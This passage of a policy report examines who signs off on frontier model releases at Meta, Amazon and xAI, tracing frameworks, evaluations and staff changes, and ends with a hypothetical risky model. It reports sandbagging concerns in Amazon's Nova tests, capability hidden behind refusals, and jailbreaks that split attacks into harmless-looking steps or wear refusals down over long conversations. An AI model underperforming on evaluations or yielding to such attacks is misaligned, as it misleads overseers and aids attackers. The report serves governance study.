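Meta has reportedly reduced its risk review staff and automated some of their work, which matters for the company-wide launch review. Software can check that a required filter is switched on, but it is much less suited to deciding whether the filter is adequate against a determined attacker, or to telling a senior executive that a launch must wait. Most launches at Meta are small product changes for which automation may be sensible, and the reports don't show that frontier models now get less human attention. However, the launch review is one of the few checks that might be independent of Wang, so losing experienced reviewers would do more harm at Meta than at a company with a separate safety executive.

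### The pressure to publish weights

Meta's plans for open models may test the two officers more than any release so far. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that in August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on Muse Spark's outputs, and planned to do the same with Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI.

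If Meta published the model's weights, many of the safeguards behind the "moderate or lower" ratings would fail, because users could retrain the model to remove its refusals. Meta left such retraining out of its April and June tests because users had no access to the weights. Before an open release, its framework requires the company to consider attackers who can retrain the model.

Muse Spark 1.1 had a high rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Meta couldn't rule out a high rating for cyber risk. If version 1.2 is at least as capable, the officers would need strong evidence that it remains safe when run outside Meta's servers. The director might reasonably object. Wang would then have to choose between accepting a subordinate's objection and going ahead with a release that his boss had publicly supported.

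## Amazon's senior leaders and the evaluation report

Under the *Frontier Model Safety Framework* that Amazon published in February 2025, a senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel are told if a model is dangerous. "Senior leadership", a less precisely defined group, then decides whether the model can launch. Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year, but it appears not to have published a replacement by early December 2026.

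### The governance clause

The framework sets a capability threshold for each of three dangers. A model crosses the first if it could help a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second if it would let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It crosses the third if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of other models that pose severe risks.

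Amazon tests its models in two stages. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most a model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" measures how well its protections work. If the first stage puts a model above a threshold, three things should follow:

1. The team that ran the evaluation reports the result to senior leadership. It sends the report to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
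2. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will measure them, and approves the safeguards before deployment.
3. Senior leadership reviews the safeguards evaluation "as part of a go/no-go decision".

Amazon uses the word "approve" only for the safeguards. For the launch itself, the leaders review a report as part of a decision, and Amazon doesn't explicitly say that they make that decision. They almost certainly do, since the clause mentions nobody else. A model above a threshold also can't launch without approved safeguards, so the leaders can stop its release by withholding approval, and their role therefore counts as sign-off.

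Amazon doesn't say that senior leaders may accept a dangerous model if its benefits are large. They must judge whether safeguards are "appropriate", a term Amazon explains only with examples, such as preventing malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability.

This is still a big improvement on 2023, when the UK government asked AI companies under what conditions they would consider deployment unsafe. Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), gave no threshold and named no decision-maker. Amazon wrote that measuring frontier models was an evolving science and that its Titan models posed no added safety risk compared with a baseline such as internet access.

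In this clause, Amazon promises to withhold models only from public release, so its own staff may use a model before anyone has approved the safeguards. The clause also doesn't define "frontier", by computing power or otherwise, or identify who decides whether a model qualifies.

The framework does not cover other companies' models, even when Amazon sells them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in December 2026 at re:Invent, the annual Amazon Web Services (AWS) conference, that eligible customers could use GPT-6 Cyber through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools*. The framework gives Amazon's senior leaders no role in approving that model.

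### Who counts as senior leadership

The evaluation team reports to "senior leadership" by sending its report to the three recipients, so the wording suggests that they are the senior leadership. But "legal counsel" could be the company's top lawyer or a more junior one who works with the model business. Amazon may also have meant a wider group that includes Andy Jassy, its chief executive. No rule covers what happens if the three recipients disagree.

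| If "senior leadership" means | Can the chief security officer stop a launch? | Who could overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The three recipients, who must all agree | Yes | Jassy |
| The three recipients, by majority | Only with one other vote | Jassy |
| The senior vice president, after hearing the other two | No | Jassy |
| Jassy and his top executives | Only by persuading Jassy | The board |

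The first reading would give a veto to someone who doesn't build or sell models. The third would leave the decision with the head of the business and make the others advisers. Amazon could follow either one without breaking its framework, so California's rule that companies must comply with their published frameworks does little to settle who decides.

It is even less clear who signs off on a model that stays below every threshold. Amazon promises that the model's results "will be reviewed during launch processes", but doesn't say who will review them. The sentence about the go/no-go decision comes straight after the rules for models that have crossed a threshold, so it seems to apply only to those models. Senior leaders could still arguably decide on the others too, because the sentence isn't expressly limited to models above a threshold and Amazon promises a safeguards evaluation for every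 frontier model.

### From Rohit Prasad to Peter DeSantis

Rohit Prasad led Amazon's AGI organisation, which built the Nova models, from 2023 until the end of 2025. Nusca and Goldman reported in Fortune that his departure was something of a surprise, since he had just discussed the latest Nova models at re:Invent.

Jassy announced the change in a December 2025 message to staff, which Amazon published. He put Peter DeSantis, who had worked at the company for 27 years and would report directly to him, in charge of a new organisation for AI models, chips and quantum computing. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics and AI researcher, took over the team that builds the base model. DeSantis is the recipient the framework describes, because he leads the organisation that includes Abbeel's team and is the one with the title, according to Amazon's *5 things to know about Peter DeSantis*.

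Amazon launched its Nova 2 models at re:Invent, shortly before Jassy's message, so Prasad was the relevant senior vice president at the time. DeSantis had the job when Amazon published the safety evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite on 27 January 2026.

| Post | At the Nova 2 launch, December 2025 | December 2026 | Reporting steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior vice president for model development | Rohit Prasad | Peter DeSantis | 0 |
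| Chief security officer | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Probably 1 |
| Legal counsel | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 1 or more |

Amazon's announcements and filings should show who was chief security officer on a given date. They are less likely to show who held the third post, because Amazon hasn't made clear which lawyer it means. The count for the chief security officer is based on the assumption that this person reports to Jassy, as people in such posts often do.

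DeSantis's count is zero because he answers for the models' commercial success. In his first interview in the job, in Mint's *Amazon tries its low-cost approach to winning the AI race*, he talked about speeding up Nova's development and making it cheaper so that more companies would choose Amazon. He is the first person on the report's distribution list, and a report that a model has crossed a threshold would threaten these goals.

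He may now report to Matt Garman, the head of AWS, rather than to Jassy. By December 2026 MarketBeat gave his title as "AWS senior vice president", though that could be loose wording for an executive who was speaking at an AWS event. If he does report to Garman, another executive with models to sell could overrule him.

### The responsible AI governance programme

Amazon also makes the framework part of its "Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program". The stated aim is "visibility" across the company into what the framework requires and whether teams follow it. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a little more detail. It is a voluntary filing published on the AI website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

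A central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policy reviews, updates and compliance. Other responsible AI teams around the company write requirements for the "builder teams" that make products. These responsible AI teams also assess how well the builders meet the requirements "as implementation continues to advance", which suggests that some of this work was unfinished in October 2025.

Amazon doesn't publicly name the leader of the central team or say who that person reports to, and it doesn't describe any power for the team to refuse a release. The team may have more authority under internal rules, and staff who check compliance can often delay a launch by pointing out a missing step. But on the published evidence, the team coordinates and assesses, so its sign-off entry is "none stated".

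The OECD's form includes a question on how a company has built AI risk management into its governance. Amazon's answer does not mention its board, its chief security officer or the senior leaders who make the go/no-go decision under the framework. Amazon could easily have used the answer to explain how the programme and that decision fit together.

### What the Nova evaluations record

Amazon's evaluations of two Nova models are the best evidence of how the framework works in practice. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covers what was then the company's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers a later reasoning model. Both papers list the authors' affiliation as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI".

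| Danger | Who judged it | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nemesys Insights, an outside firm | Below threshold, with a warning on biology | Below threshold, with some radiological uplift |
| Cyberattacks | Amazon's security teams for Premier; "expert red teams" for Lite | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Automated AI research | Amazon, then METR, an outside nonprofit | Below threshold | Below threshold |

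The warning on biology was that Nova Premier came close to the threshold without crossing it. Nemesys asked the model 120 questions about synthetic biology and microbiology, and three experts scored each answer blind. The model refused 17% and partly deflected another 18%, but it directly answered 44 questions that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold, though it described the analysis as limited and exploratory.

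Amazon's clause doesn't require the evaluation team to send a result like this to senior leadership, because the model stayed below the threshold. A chief security officer would surely want to know about it, though. Krishna and colleagues don't say whether anyone outside the evaluation team saw the finding before release.

For Nova 2.0 Lite, Nemesys ran a much larger study, with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below the overall weapons threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on those topics. This is the only change under the fifth step, and a useful one, though there is no sign that product leaders resisted it. Krishna and colleagues don't identify who ordered it or make clear whether it came before the launch.

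Deciding that this uplift didn't cross the threshold also took judgement, because a test score can't show whether "meaningful" uplift is "material". Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to make and use a weapon reliably. Better planning is some way short of a working weapon, so the conclusion is reasonable.

Other results were less worrying. On Cybench, a hacking test that Meta also uses, Nova 2.0 Lite solved 15% of the challenges with step-by-step guidance. That was twice as many as Nova Premier but far fewer than Meta's Muse Spark, although the two companies may have run the test differently.

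Neither paper identifies a person or group that approved the release. Both papers conclude that their models are "safe for public release" and thank the outside reviewers, but they don't mention senior leadership, a go/no-go meeting or the three recipients. Since neither model crossed a threshold, the clause didn't require a report, and the entry for the escalation route is "no known use". If senior leaders decide on every frontier model, they have approved at least two with no public record of the decision.

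### What the outside reviewers agreed to

Both papers claim that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release, but the reviewers' reported conclusions are narrower. Nemesys looked at weapons and METR at automated AI research. For Nova Premier, Amazon's own cybersecurity teams made the judgement on cyberattacks, and no outside reviewer is credited with checking it.

The paper prints METR's statement on Nova 2.0 Lite in full. METR believed that the model did not cross the AI research threshold, and based that conclusion mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon had supplied. It didn't comment on weapons or cyberattacks, or on whether Amazon should release the model. METR also received information that helped it estimate an upper limit on the delay between internal use and public deployment, a period that the framework's release rule doesn't cover.

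The outside reviews still improve the process. METR re-scored Nova Premier's work on six research tasks and confirmed that every solution either failed or performed far worse than the reference. Nemesys reported a finding that was awkward for Amazon, and Amazon published it. But reviewers who give an opinion on one of three thresholds don't have the authority to sign off on the model, and Amazon could have ignored them without breaking its framework.

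### Inability or refusal

Amazon left Nova Premier's refusals and filters on in some first-stage tests, which are meant to measure the model's maximum capabilities. This is the evaluation's main technical weakness, and it affects who gets to decide.

In one hacking challenge, Amazon's content filters blocked the model before it could write a working attack. On some cryptographic puzzles it described the right method but didn't finish, which Krishna and colleagues attributed to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". They meant this as reassurance, but if they are right, Nova Premier may have been capable of more than it showed, and somebody who got past the refusals could have used that capability. Amazon's security teams also based their conclusion partly on the model's "capable guardrails", which belong to the second stage.

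METR also found that Amazon's policy filters were active in some trials of the research tests. It recommended repeating certain probes with the safeguards off to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability. Krishna and colleagues do not report whether Amazon repeated them.

Nova Premier was probably below the threshold anyway. It solved very few hacking challenges, and METR saw no hidden ability behind its refusals on the research tasks. Letting safeguards lower a model's measured capability would be much riskier with a stronger model, because a dangerous one could score below the threshold and never reach the senior leaders.

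### Ergo and the open weights

Amazon has since moved away from most of the models it evaluated. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company was winding down most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model. Nova 2 Lite stayed in use.

DeSantis introduced Ergo, a new large model built for software development and for agents that carry out long tasks, at re:Invent on 1 December. Amazon published the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and customers can run it on their own servers, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026).

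On two of the benchmarks that Amazon presented, Ergo beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and came second to the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to 金 (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*. DeSantis described more modest results from Amazon's private evaluations, in which Ergo beat the other open models but fell short of the latest closed ones. Even if Ergo is only that capable, it is probably far stronger than Nova Premier. A model that is good at writing and debugging code may also be good at finding flaws to attack.

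Amazon's reasoning about the Nova models doesn't apply to Ergo, because Krishna and colleagues judged those models safe with filters and continuous monitoring in place, and these don't protect downloaded copies. The framework has no separate rule for publishing weights, but it lists training that makes models resistant to malicious fine-tuning as an example of a safeguard. Such training would matter a great deal for Ergo.

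It is not confirmed whether Amazon published an evaluation of Ergo under the framework. Amazon promised to release safety information in connection with each frontier launch, but the Nova 2.0 Lite paper came out nearly two months after that model, so a delay wouldn't be unusual. The first thing to check in an evaluation is whether the testers removed Ergo's refusals before measuring what it could do. If they found Ergo crossed a threshold, the clause would have had its first real use, and DeSantis would have received a report on the model he was about to present on stage.

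He had strong reasons to want the launch. Amazon had cut back most of its other models to build this one. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) described the conference as evidence that the company was determined to be more than an infrastructure provider.

### The evaluation team's independence

The team that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold probably works for DeSantis. The affiliation on the paper, "Amazon Nova Responsible AI", links the team to the Nova models, which Jassy's message put under DeSantis. An affiliation doesn't prove a reporting line, and the team may have moved since January 2026. If the inference is right, the testers' boss runs the model business, as Ellis's boss did in the Corvane example.

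DeSantis's organisation has also had more control over its staff than most of Amazon. The AGI group had its own job levels and pay structure to compete for talent, according to Mint's *Amazon layoffs*, which relays Business Insider's reporting. In July 2026 Amazon confirmed that it was cutting jobs there but did not disclose how many (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). Nothing indicates that the cuts affected the evaluators or were meant to punish anyone for an unwelcome result. Still, the people who evaluate the models can lose their jobs when Amazon reorganises the business that builds them.

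The layoffs came when Amazon closed AGI Lab, a research group it had formed in 2024. The framework lists the "Amazon AGI SF Lab", apparently the same group, as one of the ways the company invests in AI safety research. That part of the framework is therefore out of date, and the rest may not exactly describe Amazon's current practice either.

Amazon could fix much of this without creating a new post. The evaluation team could send every result to the chief security officer, including those below the thresholds, and that officer could have a say in the testers' pay and budget. The chief security officer would then have seen Nemesys's warning about Nova Premier even if no one in the model business had passed it on.

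## xAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI has not published the name or job title of anyone who approves a Grok release. Its framework refers to "risk owners", employees responsible for managing particular risks, but it doesn't identify them or give them the power to stop a launch.

xAI (2025) described the role most specifically in a February 2025 draft, which planned to assign one risk owner each to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Çelebi (2025) reports in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company promised an updated version within three months but missed the deadline. The finished version, dated 20 August 2025, no longer mentions the three posts.

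### Three versions of the governance clause

The August version (xAI, 2025) describes who is in charge in a single sentence, which says the company "integrates the approach" of designating risk owners responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". It names no other role, and says only that "we" may take any further action, from calling the police to shutting down a system.

The second version is dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's frontier AI act took effect. In it, xAI (2025) gave risk owners the added duties of carrying out periodic audits "to enforce framework implementation" and watching for critical incidents or imminent threats.

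The current version of xAI's framework, effective 30 June 2026, mentions risk owners only under incident reporting (xAI, 2026). They still mitigate risks and watch for incidents but no longer have to carry out audits. In the two-sentence governance section, xAI says its governance practices are designed to meet legal requirements and implement the framework, and that they include managing risks and holding legal and compliance reviews.

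| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of risk owners | Mitigate risks | Mitigate risks, audit, watch for incidents | Mitigate risks, watch for incidents |
| Named person or job title | None | None | None |
| Who approves a release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Numerical limits for release | Two | The same two | None |
| Benefits may outweigh a risk | Yes, for a particular benchmark | Yes, for a particular benchmark | Not mentioned |
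| Staff who report breaches | Anonymity and protection from retaliation | Anonymity and protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation", no stated protection |

Dropping the audits may not be a step backwards. In December the people who managed a risk also audited the work, while the lines-of-defence model gives those jobs to separate groups. Legal and compliance reviews could be more independent, depending on who runs them, but xAI doesn't disclose that. The legal loss is clearer, because in the spring of 2026 xAI could have broken California's act by skipping an audit, and it has since removed the obligation to audit.

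The first of the five steps is finding the verb. The verbs for xAI's risk owners are "mitigate" and "monitor", and there are none for anyone else. The risk owners' sign-off entry is "none stated".

### How the release test changed

The August and December versions set two limits that a model had to meet before deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a biology and chemistry set that xAI wrote with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The second limit was very lenient, but anyone with the results could check whether a model had met each limit.

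Both versions also let xAI release a model despite a bad result on a particular benchmark, because the expected benefits might outweigh the risk. For example, xAI wrote that a model with a high risk of cyber misuse might be worth releasing to trusted parties if it helped defenders more than attackers. The company didn't identify who would weigh the benefits against the risk.

The June version has no numerical limits. xAI now goes ahead with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", wording borrowed from the European code. The company considers the scale and probability of harm, the safeguards and a safety margin, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment". The June version also mentions risk tiers but doesn't define them.

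The new test is stricter on paper because it covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, and it drops the sentence about benefits. But it gives the decision-maker much more discretion. A model that answers 1 in 10 restricted questions clearly fails the old test but may or may not be "acceptable" under the new one. The February 2025 draft contained eleven example thresholds, and the August version kept only the one for MASK. xAI promised in both August and December to add more limits.

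xAI released Grok 4.5 eight days after the June version took effect, which might suggest that it removed the limits to let a stronger model through. The published results point the other way. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, so it answered about 2% and 3%. It was dishonest 0.67% of the time on a modified form of MASK. These aren't exactly the December tests, but Grok 4.5 would probably have passed those as well. xAI described the honesty score in the card as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which fits the move from limits to judgement.

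It is also unclear how much testing each release gets. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. In the same document, it calls its risk evaluations a precondition for public release. Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out in July, August and September 2026. Someone must have decided how much of the process to repeat each time, and that decision affected the result before anyone judged whether the risk was acceptable.

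### Undisclosed or non-existent

When xAI doesn't name a risk owner, it may be keeping the name private, or nobody may have the job. The evidence differs for each part of the process.

Someone decides to release each Grok model, but it is unclear whether that person holds a defined role or is simply whoever is in charge at the time. xAI signed the safety chapter of the European code, so it may have given the AI Office a fuller version with job titles. The decision-maker is therefore best listed as "not disclosed".

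The risk owners probably exist too, but the evidence for them is weaker. xAI writes, "We integrate the approach of designating risk owners," which is an odd way to describe people who already have the job. No public evidence shows that any risk owner completed one of the December audits, so the entry for those audits is "no known use".

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) claims that the model scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" for knowledge that could help make biological or chemical weapons, but the June framework contains no such thresholds. xAI may be using unpublished ones, or the card may refer to limits that xAI has since abandoned.

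The nearest public figures are the examples in xAI's February 2025 draft. One was 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%. Another was 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which Grok 4.6 scored 90.0%.

This doesn't establish that xAI broke its own rules. The draft's figures were placeholders for future models, and xAI seems to have meant them for models with safeguards on, whereas it tested Grok 4.6 with safeguards off. But the comparison is a good reason to ask for the thresholds behind the claim, because an outsider can't tell how far below the threshold a score of 67.4% was, or who set the threshold.

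### Jimmy Ba and the safety staff

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who left in February 2026, was the person most clearly identified with safety at xAI. The Daily Beast's *Musk's Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* describes him as the research and safety lead. If that is accurate, he was responsible both for making the models more capable and for checking whether they were safe, as if Brook had been given Drummond's job in the Corvane example. Ba's step count would be zero, whoever he reported to. There is no evidence on whether he was a risk owner or approved releases.

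The only detailed account of safety work under Ba comes from a lawsuit by Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and was promoted to a leadership position within months. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, claiming that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safety mechanisms he had pressed for and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to xAI's leaders, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

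These are allegations, and Kim is seeking damages. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. If he is right, the fourth step has a clear answer, because the head of research could dismiss the person raising safety objections. Kim also claims that Musk expected xAI to do proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this. On that account, Musk was more cautious than the manager below him, and the pressure to cut corners came from the middle of the company.

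In the August 2025 framework, which was in force when Kim lost his job, xAI promised that employees could report breaches anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". The promise may not have covered Kim, who says he complained directly to his supervisors. The June 2026 version no longer contains it, although California's act still requires an anonymous reporting channel.

xAI has also had outside advice. When it launched in 2023, it listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. He is one of the authors of the Virology Capabilities Test, so his work has influenced how xAI measures danger. An adviser has no say over a launch unless the company grants one, and it is not confirmed that Hendrycks still advises xAI. Kim became president of the same nonprofit shortly before he sued.

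The number of people who worked on safety at xAI is not established. Reports from February 2026 give totals for the whole company. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced that week that they were leaving, and that half of the founding team had gone by then. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field), an anonymous former employee said many colleagues were disillusioned by the company's "disregard for safety". Another former employee told the same outlet that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". Neither account gives the number of safety staff who remained.

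Musk reorganised xAI the same week into four areas, none of them dedicated to safety: the chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a software company run by AI agents. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that he told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." Safety staff may work inside these areas or in a central team that he didn't mention. But nobody is known to have taken over Ba's safety role, so under the second step the entry from February 2026 is "unnamed".

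### SpaceX and the line to Musk

SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, according to a copy of xAI's news page on Longterm Wiki. The legal entity behind the June framework is still xAI LLC, which now also trades as SpaceXAI. It is a subsidiary of SpaceX, whose chief executive is Musk.

The acquisition barely changed who is at the top of the reporting line, because Musk founded xAI and already ran it. He is responsible for both Grok's sales and SpaceX's, so his count is zero. Anyone below him who accepts the risk of a release is either a product executive, with a count of zero, or someone who ultimately reports to Musk. The decision would be most independent if an officer from SpaceX's legal, security or finance departments made it. That person could be one step from Musk without working for anyone who builds Grok, as Drummond was after she moved to Castle's department.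 Nothing indicates that SpaceX has done this.

SpaceX staff have moved into xAI, but to build the product. In June 2026 Jack Garabedian, an engineer from the Starlink satellite service, took over the team of several hundred experts who train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) describes this as part of Musk's growing reliance on trusted SpaceX executives. An executive Musk trusts may find it easier than a new hire to bring him bad news, but that executive's career also depends on Musk at any of his companies.

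It is not confirmed who now leads xAI's legal and compliance reviews, which the June framework relies on, or who signs the company's filings. Its general counsel left in the year to February 2026, as did its chief financial officer and head of product engineering, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). The one visible change is that SpaceX has replaced xAI on the White House's list of parties to its accord.

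SpaceX's filings are probably the best place to look for names. The company planned to go public in June 2026, and its filings as a listed company should show whether any executive officer is responsible for AI risk. If SpaceX creates the independent board committee in the accord and appoints directors willing to disagree with Musk, the committee would be the first body dedicated to checking his decisions on AI.

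### Model cards for recent releases

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The card followed on 20 August, the same date as the first finished framework. Since then xAI has published cards more promptly, though it is not always clear whether they were ready for the launch.

| Model | Released | Date on the card | Delay |
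|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | At least 34 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None, but disputed |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The release date for Grok 4.5 comes from a wiki, systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, so the six-day gap is approximate. The dispute over Grok 4.6 comes from the trade publication Forkast, which criticised xAI for releasing the model without a model card. xAI may have posted the card later that day, or Forkast may have missed it.

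xAI also published cards for two models in between, and used the same in-house refusal test in both. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reused a set of single requests that it had written for Grok 4. This makes the models easier to compare, but a set of single requests doesn't test whether a user can wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation. By August 2026 xAI had added such tests, and Grok 4.6 gave in to 1.0% of the long attacks.

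The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 don't identify who approved the release or mention a risk owner. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI thanks 14 outside organisations by name, but most of them tested skills such as coding, legal work and mechanical design. xAI says outside evaluators also confirmed its results on the model's hacking abilities with the safeguards removed, but that passage doesn't name them.

The results for Grok 4.6 were mixed enough that releasing it required judgment. It refused every dangerous biology and chemistry question in xAI's main test and resisted standard attempts to get around its safeguards far better than Grok 4.5. On another set of such attempts, its rate of giving harmful help rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, and its dishonesty score rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. These figures are all low, and releasing the model may well have been reasonable. But the June framework required somebody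 to conclude that the overall risk was acceptable, and the card does not record that conclusion.

Five days after the launch, xAI corrected the Grok 4.6 card's figures on four tests, including those for honesty, self-harm and refusing to help with cyberattacks. The people who accepted the risk may have already had the right figures, but if they relied on the card's original ones, they based their decision on wrong results.

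The company said Grok 4.7 had new safeguards and had set records on two tests of whether models block malicious requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). One of the tests, HackerBench, is xAI's own.

xAI is not known to have refused or delayed a Grok release on safety grounds. It released Grok 4.5 and 4.6 to developers first, holding them back from its consumer apps and X. This could have been a precaution, but xAI gave no reason, and both models were designed mainly for coding and office work.

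### The image scandal of early 2026

The clearest example of xAI changing Grok for safety reasons came after the public had been harmed. In early 2026, users around the world were getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including on X. After some delays, xAI said it had updated the chatbot to block such images. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the app, the website and the account on X, and rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 22 January.

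xAI had reason to expect the problem. Çelebi mentioned in May 2025 that Grok would remove clothing from photos of women on request, at least seven months before the scandal. In the December framework, the company presented Grok's availability on X as a safety advantage, because xAI was "observing and rapidly responding" to risks there. Monitoring of this kind finds problems only once people can use the model, so it can't replace a decision before release.

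xAI's framework may not have assigned the risk of sexual image abuse to anybody. The December version focused on malicious use and loss of control, particularly events that could kill many people or cost a billion dollars. The June version adds harmful manipulation but not sexual images, though xAI says it may assess other risks. A risk owner for weapons or cyberattacks would have had no clear duty to act on image abuse, and xAI has not disclosed whether anyone was responsible for it. xAI says it "may" review an incident afterwards to improve its processes, but no public review of this incident is known.

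SpaceX seems to have told its investors more about the cost. According to SOURCE // NEWS's *SpaceX Lists Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as Regulatory Risk in IPO Filing*, its share-sale filing listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a regulatory and reputational risk and disclosed $530 million set aside for possible litigation losses, partly over sexualised images. The article is a repost, so the filing is the better source for both claims. A loss of that size would give SpaceX's finance and legal staff a strong reason to want a say in Grok releases, but there is no sign that they have one.

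## One risky model followed through the four companies

The four frameworks divide the work differently and use different words for it, so it is hard to see from the clauses alone who would act in a real case. Following one hypothetical model through all four makes this easier to see.

### The case

Suppose a company has trained its own model, called Lantern, and plans to launch it in seven days. Training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which should bring Lantern under any of the four frameworks. If Lantern had come from OpenAI instead, Microsoft's approval clause would not apply, and it is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists to review the model.

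The last round of tests produces three worrying results:

- Lantern solves 17 of 20 simple hacking puzzles in one category, with ten attempts at each.
- In a simulated company network with ordinary defences, it breaks in and reaches the target data without setting off an alarm. It manages this once in ten attempts.
- It finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and writes a working attack, which a student with some knowledge of hacking could then use.

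Engineers add refusals and filters that stop almost every direct request, but when testers split an attack into harmless-looking steps, 40% of their attempts get through. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tries five times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once.

The head of product proposes to launch on schedule and improve the filters afterwards. Ferris, the evaluator who ran the network test, thinks the launch should wait.

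Below, an answer is "stated" if the company's framework gives it, "inferred" if it follows from the framework's wording or other evidence, and "unknown" otherwise.

### Who learns of the result

Amazon has the clearest rule. The evaluation team must report the result to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel (stated). Crossing a threshold triggers the report, so all three should receive it even if nobody has proposed a launch yet.

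At Meta, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk have to rate the model before engineers add safeguards, so both learn of the result early (stated). The research or product teams review the later assessment of residual risk (stated), so the head of product would see the case against his launch before anyone decided whether to go ahead.

Microsoft's executive officers receive the test results with a recommendation to deploy (stated). They may therefore not learn of the original result until someone wants to launch the model, which could be after the model team has spent three months repairing the filters (inferred).

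xAI's risk owners watch for critical incidents and imminent threats, and their sources include internal testing and automatic alerts when a model breaches a threshold. One of them would probably hear about Lantern (inferred). But a bad test result isn't necessarily an "incident", and xAI doesn't specify whom the risk owner should tell.

### Who classifies the risk

Meta leaves the least room for argument. Lantern's score of 17 out of 20 (85%) is above the 75% limit, so Meta provisionally rates it high risk and holds the launch until harder tests are complete. This is the only automatic hold in the four frameworks. The two officers then set the rating (stated). Meta's general rule for a high cyber rating is "reliable and consistent success" on realistic challenges, but its example is a model that solves a single network challenge within ten attempts without setting off an alarm. Lantern meets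 the example but arguably not the general rule, so the officers could still disagree about the rating.

Microsoft doesn't identify who assigns the rating. Lantern fits Microsoft's description of a high cyber risk, which is meaningful uplift for a low-to-medium skilled attacker, such as by finding unknown flaws. However, the raters may also consider how much Lantern adds to the tools attackers already have, including open-weight models. If a free model could do most of what Lantern does, they could rate Lantern as medium.

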